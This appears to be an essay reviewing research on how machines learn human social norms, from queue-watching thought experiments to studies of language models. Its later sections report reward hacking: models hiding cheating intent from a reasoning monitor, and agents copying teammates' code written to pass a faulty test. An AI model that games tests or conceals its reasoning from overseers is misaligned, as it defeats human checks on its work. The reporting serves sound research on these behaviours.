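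The third customer has a strong conscience, but her hurry cancels most of its effect. If she were in a greater hurry, with convenience at −2.41, the total would be −0.41 and she would push in 60 times in 100, though she would still think it just as wrong. A machine that treated people's usual behaviour as their standard would then infer the opposite of hers.

The machine could try to separate habit from conscience by watching the same customers at an unfamiliar shop with a different way of queuing, where habit should have less influence. Researchers similarly test whether a rat presses a lever out of habit by changing the value of the reward. But the shop test assumes that conscience carries over to new places better than habit does, which the camera can't confirm.

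The averages may not describe any individual, either. Perhaps 60 customers always wait, 30 wait only when someone is watching, and 10 never wait. That would produce the same totals, but the first group might all have strong consciences and the last group none. The machine could check for this split by following each customer for several weeks, though its records wouldn't show why the 60 always waited.

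### What a rebuke adds

Suppose the camera also has a microphone. A man slips his basket in near the front, and a woman says, "Oi, the back's over there." Her objection suggests that queueing is more than a preference, which a month of silent waiting would not show, because people who merely like strolling have no reason to object when someone else pushes in. Li and colleagues make a similar distinction in their work on simulated newcomers. Compliance narrows down what the norm could be, but a sanction is direct evidence of what the group forbids.

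We can estimate how strongly one rebuke suggests that a norm exists. Suppose 30 per cent of people who push into a queue are rebuked if there is a norm against it, and 1 per cent are rebuked if there isn't, because somebody is in a bad mood. One rebuke then makes the odds that there is a norm 30 times higher. An ignored offence lowers the odds only slightly, multiplying them by 0.70 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.71, so it would take about ten ignored offences to cancel out one rebuke.

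Rebukes are often less clear than this one. *Reading the Room* (2026) observes that people usually enforce norms through silence, avoidance or a disapproving look, and that these may not show which rule somebody broke. If the woman had only glared, the man might have thought she disliked his basket. The machine would have to compare many glares to find out what they had in common.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes sanctions as signals to bystanders about what counts as acceptable. A newcomer who overhears the woman's rebuke may wait her turn next time because she now knows the rule, or because she is afraid of the woman. The woman may think the rule is silly but enforce it to please her neighbours. Her rebuke is therefore good evidence of a norm but weaker evidence that she holds a moral standard.

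### What an excuse adds

If the man answers, "Sorry, I've left the baby in the car", the machine learns more. His pushing in, filmed without sound, would be evidence against the norm, but his excuse is evidence for it, because he apparently expects the woman to think that people should wait their turn and that a baby is a good reason not to. If other customers accept this excuse but jeer at a man who says he is hungry, the machine can also learn what exceptions the rule has.

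This was Lewis's starting point, and it partly answers the problem raised by his second fact, because people who break a standard often say things that reveal it. But they may say them only to avoid a row.

His feelings would help settle this. According to *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), people who comply mainly out of guilt or shame may have internalised a rule. If they comply mainly because of other people's anger and sanctions, a social norm is more likely. A machine can't observe guilt, but it might observe the man coming back alone and moving his basket to the end of the line. That would be better evidence of guilt than an apology, since he gains nothing by it if he thinks nobody will know.

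Armstrong and Mindermann's proof still applies to rebukes and excuses, because it covers everything a person does, including talking. A man who wanted to be scolded but was hopeless at making it happen might say the same things as a man who wanted to avoid it. To learn from rebukes and excuses, the machine has to assume that people mostly rebuke what they disapprove of and mostly give excuses they think others will accept. These assumptions are reasonable, but the builders have to supply them or find another source for them. A few modest assumptions of this kind might be enough to rule out the silliest explanations, which makes the proof less alarming.

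### Principles with weights

Two research projects show what a learner can do once its designers have built in some structure. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, assume that people care about others according to six general principles, and that a learner must work out how much weight each person gives each one. The principles cover oneself, relatives, one's own group, everyone, people with whom one exchanges favours, and members of a wider cooperative community.

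In the model, a person's overall satisfaction is

(1 − c) × own welfare + c × weighted sum of other people's welfare

where c is how much the person cares about others in general. The weight on each other person depends mainly on which principles apply to them. Choices then follow the same kind of probabilistic rule as in inverse reinforcement learning.

Principles let the learner predict how someone will treat a person it has not seen before. If a woman lets her brother go ahead of her in the queue but not her neighbour, the learner can guess what she will do when her sister arrives. The learner also assumes that people in the same group tend to have similar weights, so watching her helps it predict what her friends will do.

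Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated 20 people in two groups, with a learner that mostly saw its own relatives and group. The learner's estimates improved as it went from 500 observations to 2,000. It quickly inferred the weights of its relatives and its own group, but its estimates for the other group remained uncertain. It took longer to identify which pairs of people exchanged favours than who belonged to the cooperative community.

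This shows that a learner with the right assumptions can learn a lot from limited evidence. But the simulated people did choose according to the six principles, so the learner's assumptions about them were correct by design. Real people may follow principles that are not on the list, such as "put your basket at the back", which is not about whose welfare matters.

The model also has trouble with Lewis's second fact. The same weights determine how people act and how they judge others, so apart from random error and special feelings about particular people, nobody in the model breaks their own standard. A man who always put himself first would appear to have a moral theory in which he mattered most, even if he was ashamed of himself. The learner sees judgments as well as decisions, so another version could give each person two sets of weights, one for what they do and one for what they approve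 of.

### Norms apart from desires

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, keep what people want separate from the norms they follow. Each of their simulated agents has its own desires, and breaking a norm subtracts something from its reward:

total reward = own reward − expected cost of breaking norms

A learner assumes that other people share a set of norms and that most people follow them, then notices when someone seems to act against their own interests. If everyone in a queue wants bread quickly, for example, it is hard to explain without a norm why someone would walk past a gap near the front and go to the back. If 10 per cent of people would do that without a norm and 90 per cent would with one, each person seen doing it makes the odds of a norm nine times higher.

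Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this in a simulated orchard, where agents ate apples and river pollution slowed the growth of new apples. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including a ban on picking apples in other agents' territory and a duty for cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30 per cent dirty. A newcomer watched them for 300 time steps and considered 68 possible norms, and no agent punished another.

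Earlier programs that learned norms by trial and error needed millions of steps. On average, the newcomer learned 83 per cent of the five real norms. But only 32 per cent of the norms it inferred were real, so for every four real norms it also accepted about nine others.

Some of these mistakes were minor, because many of the 68 norms overlapped. For example, an agent that must clean the river when it is 30 per cent dirty must also clean it at 40 per cent. One of the more revealing mistakes was the newcomer's conclusion that agents must not move when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty. It had never seen anyone move in those conditions, but only because the cleaner never let the river get that dirty.

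The newcomer also made the opposite mistake and doubted a norm that did exist. Farmers had a duty to pay their cleaners in apples, but they had to chase the cleaners around the orchard to do so and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer was only about 40 per cent confident that this duty existed. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say that a better learner would distinguish a norm that people fail to keep from one that does not exist, since many human obligations are hard to fulfil.

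Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's method for inferring norms from behaviour depends on most people complying most of the time, so it would do worse with a standard that people sincerely hold but seldom live up to, such as not gossiping about their friends. Rebukes and excuses might provide the missing evidence. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that sanctions can be evidence that a norm exists as well as a reason to follow it, and that their framework could include sanctions.

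Other researchers have tried to learn norms as explicit rules, which have the advantage that people can read them and say when they are wrong. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews work that infers norms from behaviour and writes them in a formal logic of time. It also reviews an argument that inverse reinforcement learning alone cannot capture norms that change with context.

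### Norms people hold and norms that are right

Even if a machine overcame all of these difficulties and accurately listed the norms that people in a town hold, the list would not show whether any of them were right. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, object on these grounds to building ethical machines purely by observation. Facts about what people do or think don't imply anything about what anyone ought to do unless we add a premise that already contains an "ought". For example, "few people tell the truth" doesn't imply that lying is acceptable.

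An earlier paper, *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018), challenges the obvious additional premise that machines ought to have our values. It argues that people do not even want to have the values they observe in one another, because they know they will observe bad behaviour as well as good. Its example is a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. This worked because the pedestrians were considerate, and on a crowded New York street the wheelchair might have learned to jostle people instead.

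This objection is strong against copying behaviour but weaker against learning norms from rebukes and excuses. New Yorkers who jostle one another may also complain about jostling, and a machine that learned from their complaints could behave more politely than they do.

But people also hold bad norms. The earlier paper mentions Pennsylvania's constitutional convention of 1838, which voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote. An observer who studied the delegates' votes, speeches and quarrels might have learned exactly what most of them thought was right, even though it was wrong.

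Kim and colleagues' objection leaves open whether a machine can learn what people think is right. They give "Many people find deception to be unethical" as an example of a purely descriptive statement, and a machine could determine whether it is true with the right evidence and assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to the gap between "is" and "ought", but it concerns the earlier step of inferring what people want from what they do.

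Kim and colleagues propose that machines should get their ethical principles from philosophical argument, and use observation only to check the facts that those principles make relevant. One of their principles is that your reasons for doing something must still make sense if everyone with the same reasons did it too. Suppose a thief takes a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone in his position did the same, shops would lock up their watches and he couldn't get away with it, so his reasons fail the test. A machine could learn from observation how shops respond to theft, but not that the test is the right one.

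The same test would forbid pushing in at the bakery, because if everyone who wanted bread sooner pushed in, nobody would get it sooner by doing so. But it also seems to forbid swimming at dawn to have the beach to oneself, which is harmless. Kim and colleagues could reply that the swimmer's reasons need a more careful description. Somebody would then have to decide which description was correct, and would probably choose one that allowed the swim.

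## What machines have learned of human norms

In *Culturally-attuned AI* (2025), Oliveira, Li and colleagues at the University of Washington tested whether a machine could learn a group's generosity by watching its members, as the researchers think children do. They had 300 adults in the United States, 190 who described themselves as White and 110 as Latino, play an online cooking game involving onions.

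### Onions across a bridge

Each player controlled a chef who earned 10 points for every onion soup delivered in a 60-second round. A second chef worked next door, where the onions were much further from the stove. Whenever this chef walked empty-handed past a small bridge between the kitchens, an exclamation mark appeared as a call for help. The player could leave an onion on the bridge, but this took time away from making soup. The second chef was a computer program, though the players did not know it.

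In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. The researchers then took 2,958 recordings of players carrying an onion, either to the bridge or to their own pot, and used inverse reinforcement learning to train a separate program on each group. The program trained on Latino players assigned an onion in the other chef's hands 0.27 times the value of one in the chef's own pot, and the program trained on White players assigned it 0.08 times that value.

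The Latino-trained program also assigned a higher value to sharing in six new kitchen layouts, without further training. Oliveira and colleagues then tested the same values in a different game, where a program could give money to a poorer agent. The program got 1 point for each time step it had money, plus 0.27 or 0.08 if the other agent had some, and lost a point if its own money ran out. Running out therefore left it 2 points worse off than having money.

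Suppose a gift would keep the other agent out of poverty for one step, but might leave the giver with nothing for one step. The Latino-trained program should give if that risk is below 13.5 per cent (0.27 ÷ 2), and the White-trained program only if it is below 4 per cent. In the simulations, the Latino-trained program did donate more often. However, the researchers decided by hand that onions in the first game corresponded to money in the second, and they have not tested whether Latino and White people would differ in the second game.

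Players may have shared because they thought they ought to, because they enjoyed it, or because they wanted the exclamation mark to go away. Oliveira and colleagues measured only behaviour, and nobody in the game could praise or scold anyone. The programs therefore learned something closer to a habit, or to how much players would give up to help, than to a norm.

Players put about five out of every six onions in their own pots. If many of them felt that they should have helped more, the programs learned their behaviour but not the standard they fell short of. In the second round, players swapped kitchens, and half of them received help from the other chef. Those players shared more in the third round, while the others shared about as much as before. The players who had been helped seemed to be returning a favour, which looks more like a norm than their first-round behaviour does. The programs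 missed this because the researchers trained them only on the first round.

The difference between the groups may not be entirely cultural. About 78 per cent of the White players were women, compared with 52 per cent of the Latino players, and the researchers report that gender and political leaning may also have influenced how people played. Players also lost no money by being generous, because their pay was the same however many soups they made.

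*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* describes a similar kitchen with three simulated chefs, all either indifferent to their partners or slightly spiteful. The method estimates a chef's goals separately from how much the chef cares about a partner. A designer can then keep the goals and change the level of care, so the program could imitate a generous chef after observing only ungenerous ones. But the designer has to choose how generous the program should be, because the recordings don't show how generous anyone thinks a chef ought to be.

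### Learning from what people write

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, and text is full of praise, blame and excuses. To predict what follows "Sorry I'm late", a model has to learn which excuses people offer. Its training text also includes advice columns, complaints about neighbours and plain statements of the rules. So when a model predicts a norm correctly, it is drawing on what people in millions of places have said, rather than working the norm out from behaviour alone.

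In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.5 to predict the average rating Americans gave to each of 555 everyday scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. The ratings came from 555 people, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). GPT-4.5's predictions accounted for 89 per cent of the variation between scenarios and missed by an average of 0.68 points. Every participant's ratings were further from the average than GPT-4.5's predictions. Three later models, answering in whole numbers as people had to, each came closer than at least 96 per cent of the participants.

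This comparison favored the models because they were predicting an average while people were giving their own opinions. Someone who likes singing on buses may still know that most people don't. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* describes a fairer test, in which 320 people also estimated the average. The six models still clearly beat the average person. People often chose extreme ratings even when estimating an average.

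The models made some strange mistakes, and they often made the same ones. The table shows four of the scenarios that GPT-4.5 got most wrong.

| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in church | 6.4 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Reading in class | 7.9 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
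| Kissing at the movies | 4.6 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 6.1 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that people imagined someone in church reading a hymn or a prayer, while most of the models treated reading as a distraction from the service. Mumbling is the politest way to talk during a film, even though it sounds rude. The models may have overrated how acceptable it is to kiss in a cinema because books and films often show couples doing it but rarely show the people behind them getting annoyed.

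Shared mistakes also make it less useful to ask several models. If four people make unrelated errors of similar size, averaging their answers cuts the typical error in half. The correlation between two models' errors in this study averaged about 0.49, so averaging four equally accurate models would cut the typical error by only about a fifth. Adding people helps more because their mistakes differ from the models'.

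These results show that a learner without built-in moral rules can learn a great deal about norms from language. They are weaker evidence about how children learn, because a model trains on far more words than a child hears and because people wrote those words. If people are born with moral feelings, those feelings have influenced what they praise and complain about, and a model could pick up their effects from the text.

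### Norms that people seldom write about

These models predict American norms much better than they predict how norms differ between countries. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models to estimate the average ratings from the survey of 90 societies described earlier. On average, the differences the models estimated between societies were less than half as large as the real ones. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. The correlation between their estimates and the real ratings averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match.

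The models did best on kissing and flirting and badly on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. If so, we would expect this pattern from a learner that depends on commentary. Hardly anyone writes about where it is acceptable to read a newspaper, although anyone who lived in the country could see where people do it.

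Asking in the local language helped only a little. None of the models correctly estimated how Algeria differed from Saudi Arabia, whether the researchers asked in English or Arabic. When the researchers named no society, the models' answers were closest, or in one case second closest, to the answers they gave for the United States. Those answers were not especially close to what Americans had said, so the models were defaulting to their own estimates of American views.

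The bias extends to moral concerns. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports research in which language models tended to overestimate the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimate those of people elsewhere.

The survey samples were mostly students, which might have put the models at a disadvantage. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about students, it did hardly any better.

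### Delphi

Researchers can teach a model moral judgments directly, rather than relying on what it picks up from ordinary text. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained Delphi on 1.7 million judgments, mostly from educated white Americans working online. Delphi matched these people's judgments 92.8 per cent of the time on situations that were not in its training data. GPT-4, which had no such training and is now an old model, did so 79.5 per cent of the time.

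Delphi could also handle some exceptions. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It reached 86.9 per cent agreement after training on a thousandth of the examples, which suggests that the underlying language model had already learned much of what the task required.

A model can closely match people's judgments and still be wrong. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares Delphi to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer maths questions. That system would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

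Jiang and colleagues looked for mistakes of this kind by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people into statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted any disagreement as bias. Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3 per cent of the statements overall, but with about 6 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class, such as homeless people. When the researchers reworded the statements to say that people *should* have the right, the overall figure fell to 0.2 per cent.

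This small change in wording matters because only the first version could describe how the world treats homeless people. Delphi had apparently learned some of the difference between what happens and what people think ought to happen. The onion programs could not have learned this, because nobody in their recordings ever used the word "should".

Delphi was less reliable about other cultures. It judged that eating with the left hand is normal in India and Sri Lanka, where people consider it unclean. It could also go wrong on unusual questions, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. The researchers reduced the bias by collecting more judgments on questions Delphi had got wrong. They also built a version that checks Delphi's answers against one another and against ten written moral principles. This follows the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that principles and people's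 judgments should sometimes correct each other. But people have to choose the principles, and Delphi's training data cannot show whether they chose well.

### Approval from raters

Developers usually train chatbots on people's approval as well as on text. In a common method, people read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second program learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer people choose. Developers usually assume that these choices follow the same logistic rule as in the queue of baskets, with V now the difference between the two answers' scores. If 80 out of 100 raters prefer a polite answer to a rude one, the polite answer's score should be about 1.39 higher. The developers then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

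This is a form of social reinforcement, with ratings in place of praise and scolding. But a child already minds being scolded, while a rating affects a language model only because developers built a procedure that uses it. Training also normally stops before the public uses the model. The boy with the sweets would gradually forget his lesson if nobody scolded him again, but a model's training will not fade in this way once its settings stop changing.

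Raters can reward only what they notice. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) notes that models trained to produce what people prefer tend to agree with their users' views. Vaid also describes research by Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor to look for signs of cheating in models' written reasoning. When the monitor's verdict became part of the reward, models under strong pressure to score well kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention. This result fits Adam Smith's view that a creature that wanted only approval would learn to hide its vices.

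### Copying a teammate's cheat

Vaid tested how AI agents behave when they can see both what others do and whether it is accepted. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents built on language models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests used to check its work was faulty and would reject a correct solution. The instructions prohibited writing code specially to pass the tests and required agents to report any problem they could not solve as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code specially to pass the faulty test.

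In many of the experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. The results below are for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, across several experiments with somewhat different conditions, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from teammates, working alone | 7% |
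| Only a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% |
| A cheat marked accepted, with a note that an audit had reversed this | 68% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| At least one cheating neighbour in a network of 256, with no verdicts shown | 44% |

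The instructions forbade the cheat in every row, yet these agents often copied it from others. In the networks, only 2 per cent of agents without a cheating neighbour cheated. Approval also mattered, because agents copied the same cheat much more often when the record marked it as accepted. Some cited that acceptance as a justification in their written reasoning.

The agents may also have copied cheats because the cheats showed them how to pass a test that honest code could not pass. This would help explain why so many copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected. Similarly, a person who sees a colleague caught fiddling expenses learns both that the company disapproves and how it is done.

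Warnings from honest agents worked best before the cheat was accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents copied a cheat that had no verdict, but 82 per cent copied one marked accepted. In another experiment, when one agent cheated and no one gave a warning, 61 of 80 agents followed. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

The bad example did not create a lasting norm. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The models' settings never changed, so whatever an agent learned from its teammates lasted only as long as the conversation or the notes preserved it.

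Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in training may be part of the reason, but also cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so whether a model follows a rule may depend on the setting.

### Knowing the rule and caring about it

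Predicting a norm and being moved by it are different abilities, and success at the first is little evidence of the second. An anthropologist can learn exactly when villagers expect a guest to take off his shoes, yet feel no guilt about wearing shoes at home. The agents that cheated did not have to predict anything, because the rule was in their instructions.

It is harder to test whether a norm motivates a machine. We could check whether the machine follows the norm when breaking it would benefit it and nobody seems to be watching. But the machine might comply because it suspects a test, or because it has a habit of following instructions, and these reasons could lead to different behaviour later.

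Byrnes thinks human societies depend on most people caring about norms. If something like 99 per cent of people take pride in following the rules and will go to some trouble to stop the rest from breaking them, courts and police forces can work fairly well. He expects future AI systems that learn mainly by trial and error to have no such pride. Rules would then have to withstand everyone who might gain by breaking them, including the systems responsible for enforcement, and he doubts anyone could design such rules.

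Byrnes is interested in an obvious remedy, which is to give these systems something like the Approval Reward that he thinks people have, but he strongly doubts it would work. Even if researchers worked out how to build such a reward, it might have different effects in an AI, which would not grow up in a human body, at human speed, among other people. Competition could also discourage developers from using it.

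He also shares some of the worry that a powerful AI might change itself, or find clever ways to fool people, to get more approval. People face the same temptation, but they can't easily change their own brains, and their friends often notice when they are being deceptive.

Another difficulty is that, on Byrnes's account, people's values can change with the company they keep. An AI with a similar reward might spend most of its time working with other AI agents. If it cared about their approval, it would have one more reason to copy a cheat the team had accepted.

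Byrnes has no proof that an approval-like reward would fail, and he does not claim to have one.
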